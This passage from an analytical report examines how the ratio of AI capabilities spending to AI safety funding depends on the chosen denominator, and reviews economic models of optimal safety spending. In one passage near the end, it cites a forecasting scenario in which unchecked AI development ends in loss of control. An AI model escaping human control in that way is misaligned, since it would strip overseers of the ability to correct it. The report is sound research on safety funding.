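The cost of training one model is an even narrower figure and leaves out most research spending. Epoch AI assumes that the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion in research spending. The rest went to other models, experiments and preparatory runs.

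### Staff costs

Computing is only part of the cost of research. Epoch AI breaks down the expenses of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, with other costs | Included under staff | $9.7 billion |
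| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million | $314 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million | $312 million |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research computing as on all its staff, and for Z.ai the ratio was about two and a half. Leaving out salaries would therefore understate their research spending, though not by an order of magnitude.

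By these figures, Anthropic spent between $4.1 billion and $7 billion on research in 2025, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion it spent outside computing went to research. The true amount must be between the two, because the $2.9 billion covers research staff as well as sales staff and other costs. Both totals include whatever Anthropic spent on safety research, which belongs in the numerator.

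### Company disclosures in 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filings now provide firmer figures. The company reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.808 billion.

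Epoch AI's press-based estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025 seems about right when checked against the filings. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months, including about $2 billion in the third quarter. The estimate would leave about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is a plausible increase for a company growing so quickly.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) converts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million spent in 2023, and finds that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. When spending is growing rapidly, an annual rate based on a late quarter is higher than the year's actual spending. If Anthropic spent the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 would be $28.7 billion. The compute expense covers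 both research and serving customers, so it cannot replace the research column in the table above.

Higher spending does not always buy proportionally more computing. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply.

OpenAI's 2026 figure is planned spending. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing during the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Google DeepMind has no comparable bill, as it uses its parent company's data centers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how Google divides its computing among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products.

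## How the choice of denominator changes the ratio

The ratio is a single division. If D is the investment figure and S is safety funding, both for the same year, then

R = D / S.

Suppose two writers agree on S but choose different denominators, D₁ and D₂. Their ratios differ by a factor of

(D₁ / S) ÷ (D₂ / S) = D₁ / D₂.

Corporate AI investment in 2025 was 1.69 times private AI investment, so dividing safety funding by the private total gives a ratio 1.69 times as large as dividing it by the corporate total, whether safety received $50 million or $5 billion. Better data on safety funding would make both ratios more accurate but would not change this factor.

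### Ratios for 2025

The table divides several 2025 totals by $500 million, an illustrative figure for safety funding, since McAleese's grant data stop at 2024. The last column gives the safety funding (S) that each total (D) would imply at a quoted ratio of 2,000 to 1, using S = D / 2,000. The capex total is the Financial Times count for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and the other totals come from Stanford HAI.

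| Denominator | 2025 total | Ratio if safety funding is $500 million | Safety funding implied by 2,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment | $581.69 billion | 1,163 to 1 | $291 million |
| Capex of four companies | $410 billion | 820 to 1 | $205 million |
| Private AI investment | $344.66 billion | 689 to 1 | $172 million |
| Private investment in generative AI | $170.87 billion | 342 to 1 | $85 million |
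| Private investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.22 billion | 286 to 1 | $72 million |
| All computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $23.1 billion | 46 to 1 | $12 million |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $12.4 billion | 25 to 1 | $6 million |

The highest ratio is 47 times the lowest, partly because the last two rows cover only two companies. If all other developers together spent four times as much on research computing as these two, the total would be $62 billion and the ratio would be 124 to 1, still less than half the lowest ratio based on investment deals.

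Different counts of the same denominator change the ratio much less than switching denominators does. For example, Bloomberg's lower capex count of $359 billion would give a ratio of 718 to 1 instead of 820 to 1.

Calculating the safety spending that a quoted ratio implies can rule out some denominators. A writer who quotes 2,000 to 1 for a recent year cannot sensibly be using research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic as the denominator, because that would imply $6 million for the whole safety field, and Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The investment and capex rows are harder to rule out, because they imply between $72 million and $291 million, and actual safety funding could plausibly be anywhere in that range or above it.

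The most recent year with a fairly complete estimate of safety funding is 2023, for which McAleese's figures come to about $120 million, including academic research and a rough guess for companies. The ratio of that year's corporate AI investment ($201 billion) to safety funding was 1,675 to 1, and the ratio for private investment was 870 to 1. If only the roughly $80 million from the main grantmakers is counted as safety funding, the corporate ratio rises to about 2,500 to 1. The 2,000-to-1 figure attributed to Russell falls between the two corporate ratios, so it is believable for 2023 if the broadest investment total is used, but this does not show where the figure came from.

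### Trends

The choice of denominator also affects whether the ratio seems to be rising or falling. Here is the ratio for each year if safety funding had stayed at $500 million throughout:

| Year | Corporate investment | Private investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 to 1 | 291 to 1 |
| 2022 | 507 to 1 | 226 to 1 |
| 2023 | 402 to 1 | 209 to 1 |
| 2024 | 506 to 1 | 303 to 1 |
| 2025 | 1,163 to 1 | 689 to 1 |

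When calculated with total corporate investment, the ratio falls by 44 percent from 2021 to 2023 and then nearly triples by 2025. Someone writing in 2023 could have reported that the imbalance between capabilities and safety had almost halved, even though safety spending had not increased and the ratio had fallen mainly because acquisitions dropped. When calculated with private investment, the ratio falls by only 28 percent and then rises more steeply.

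The four companies' annual accounts show more combined capex in 2023 than in 2021, so the ratio of capex to safety spending would have risen while the ratio based on deals fell. Capex growth then accelerated. Epoch AI found that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, so this ratio would also have quadrupled if safety funding had stayed constant.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on computing grew 2.8-fold, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $23.1 billion in 2025, while corporate investment grew 2.3-fold. If compute spending grew at the rates Epoch AI reported in November 2026 and safety funding stayed flat, the ratio of a company's compute spending to safety funding would triple each year for OpenAI and quadruple for Anthropic.

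Safety funding has not been constant. The change in the ratio of corporate investment to safety funding equals the growth in investment divided by the growth in safety funding. To keep pace with corporate investment between 2023 and 2025, safety funding would have had to grow 2.9-fold, from $120 million to about $347 million.

Both figures in the ratio should be from the same year. Dividing the newest investment total, $581.69 billion for 2025, by the last good estimate of safety funding, $120 million for 2023, gives 4,847 to 1. Using 2023 figures for both gives 1,675 to 1. The entire difference comes from two years of investment growth, with safety funding held at its 2023 level.

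### Following one dollar

Adding several denominators together to get a more complete one can count the same dollar more than once. Suppose Amazon pays $1 for newly issued shares in Anthropic. The AI Index adds $1 to private investment. Anthropic then pays the dollar back to Amazon to rent computing, which adds $1 to laboratory compute spending. Amazon uses it to buy a server, which adds $1 to capex. The sum of the three totals has risen by $3, but Amazon has bought only $1 worth of hardware.

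Amazon often has to build the data center before it can rent it out, so the order can differ. The rent also pays for electricity, staff and Amazon's profit, so not all of it goes to hardware. But the route is common because, as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. If Amazon put the rent into Anthropic's next funding round rather than spending it on hardware, the same dollar would count twice as private investment.

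In circular financing, an investor also supplies the company it invests in. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Of the new money, $5 billion was due upfront and the rest depended on milestones. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. If Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to supply that computing, some of Nvidia's money returns to Nvidia.

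These deals are only partly circular. Amazon's investments could cover at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments could cover at most half of Anthropic's Azure commitment. Anthropic has to get the rest mainly from customers and other investors.

Some invested money also remains unspent. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic also pays part of its computing bills with revenue from customers, which investment totals do not include.

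Corporate investment and capex partly overlap, but no one has published the size of the overlap. The combined figure for 2025 would be $581.69 billion if the corporate total already included all capex, and $991.69 billion if it included none. With $500 million for safety, the ratio would be between 1,163 to 1 and 1,983 to 1.

Adding the $23.1 billion of laboratory compute as well would raise the upper figure to 2,030 to 1. That is close to the ratio attributed to Russell, but only because the calculation uses the illustrative $500 million. The total also counts acquisitions as development spending, although most of them pay former shareholders.

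### Matching the two sides

If the denominator includes companies' internal spending, such as capex or laboratory compute, the numerator should include their internal spending on safety. Dividing grants alone by capex or compute spending counts the data centers that a company's safety researchers use but leaves out the researchers. Grants from outside donors are more comparable to investment deals, which also bring in outside money.

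Dividing capex by grants makes the ratio of investment to safety spending too high, but the ratio can also be too low. This happens when the safety figure includes Google DeepMind's safety team but is compared with private investment, which excludes what Alphabet spends on DeepMind's other research.

Leaving AI companies' own safety spending out of the numerator could clearly change the ratio. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of that year, and the rest covered research, model development, free users and internal use. If research took between 50 and 73 percent of the $8.945 billion compute bill for those six months, 6 percent of that would be roughly $270 million to $390 million. Even the lower figure is more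 than twice McAleese's estimate for the entire field in 2023. The 6 percent estimate is weak evidence, though, because it relies on best-effort labels from a single week, and the safety share may well vary from week to week.

The 6 percent figure also gives a ratio with compute on both sides. If the other 94 percent of research compute all went to capabilities, Anthropic's ratio of capabilities to safety compute was about 16 to 1. This is far below the investment ratios of hundreds or thousands to 1, but it describes one company that presents itself as focused on safety. Other laboratories may devote a smaller share of their compute to safety.

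Proposals for more safety work also often express it as a share of a single budget or resource. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers that called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would mean a ratio of 2 to 1 or lower. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. The ratio of other uses to alignment would be 4 to 1. Neither target can be compared directly with 1,000 to 1 or 2,000 to 1, because both targets use much narrower denominators.

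### The case for a broad denominator

People who prefer a broad total can argue that infrastructure makes more capable models possible. More chips allow longer training runs and more experiments, and a developer can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training models. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" in its stock-market filing.

Gan's model includes a version of this argument, in which capabilities progress depends on the amount of research compute, with diminishing returns. In the main scenario, doubling research compute makes progress about 41 percent faster at a given level of capability. The 41 percent figure is an assumption, but few people in the field would dispute that more research compute speeds up progress.

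But if a data center counts as capabilities spending because a laboratory could use it to train a stronger model, it could also count as safety spending, because the laboratory could use the same chips for safety research. Computing infrastructure is only partly fungible, however. Anthropic warns in its filing that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit its needs.

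A second objection is that much of the money goes to serving customers. This objection is stronger against capex than against laboratory spending, since paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, while cloud companies have many customers besides AI laboratories. Some of the cloud companies' hardware is also not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 12 million to 16 million may have been running, depending on how long installation took.

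Capex is the better denominator for a claim about how fast the industry is building capacity for future AI. Research budgets are much better for a claim about how developers divide their efforts between capabilities and safety. Corporate investment fits neither claim well, but it has a long published series.

### Deciding how much to spend without a ratio

Even a ratio of perfectly matched totals would not show whether safety is underfunded, because that depends on what another dollar would achieve. Two economic models address the question more directly.

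Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who can either consume income now or give up some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction. Let s be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. At the best choice,

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is relative to a year's consumption. At $10 million for a life and $56,000 of consumption per person, it is about 180. Jones first tries deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk:

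0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018.

Jones's equation justifies spending about 1.8 percent of GDP each year on AI safety. The equation does not include investment in AI capabilities. If companies doubled that investment without changing the danger or the usefulness of safety work, the ratio of capabilities to safety spending would double, but Jones's answer would stay the same. Faster development could still matter indirectly, by raising the risk or bringing it closer. The recommended share is 10.2 percent of GDP if the danger is 20 years away and 16.9 percent if it is five years away.

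In the full model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP in the baseline case. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs. In 33 percent of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Cutting the baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is enough to make the best amount zero.

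Jones's results show that the ratio is weak evidence of whether safety gets too little or too much money. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If safety should receive that much, the ratio of 2025 corporate investment to safety spending should be less than 2 to 1, and 1,163 to 1 would indicate severe underfunding. In the simulations where the best amount is zero, the same ratio would mean that safety already gets too much.

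The weakest input is effectiveness, because there is no track record of large spending on AI risk to estimate it from. The model also compares AI safety spending only with ordinary consumption. It does not include whether the money would save more lives in medicine or road safety, or whether safety organizations could use hundreds of billions of dollars well.

Gan's model covers a single laboratory and measures shares of its compute instead of dollars. It starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The ratio of capabilities to safety is therefore 10 to 1, or 19 to 1 if the denominator includes everything other than safety. These shares are assumptions based partly on Anthropic's figures. Total compute in the model doubles every six months, so safety research gets twice as much compute after six months even though its share, and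 therefore the ratio, has not changed.

Gan then asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, comparing how much each option lowers the danger with how much service customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but delays better models and the extra compute that customers could receive once development is finished. In the model's main scenario, customers lose less service for the same reduction in danger if the compute comes from them. When more than 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, they lose less if it comes from that research, because slowing it then has a smaller effect on their service.

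The risk numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in loss of control. Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent at customers' expense reduces that chance to 57.7 percent and lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety from 10:1 to 3.4:1.

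For the same total loss of service, a laboratory could lower the chance of catastrophe more by shifting its safety work earlier than by holding the ratio at 3.4 to 1, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. If it put more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and returned to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 51 percent. The ratio would begin below 1.5 to 1 and end at 10 to 1.

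The benefit also depends heavily on how productive safety research is. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 17 percentage points in the main scenario. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the same share lowers the chance by about one point, from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.
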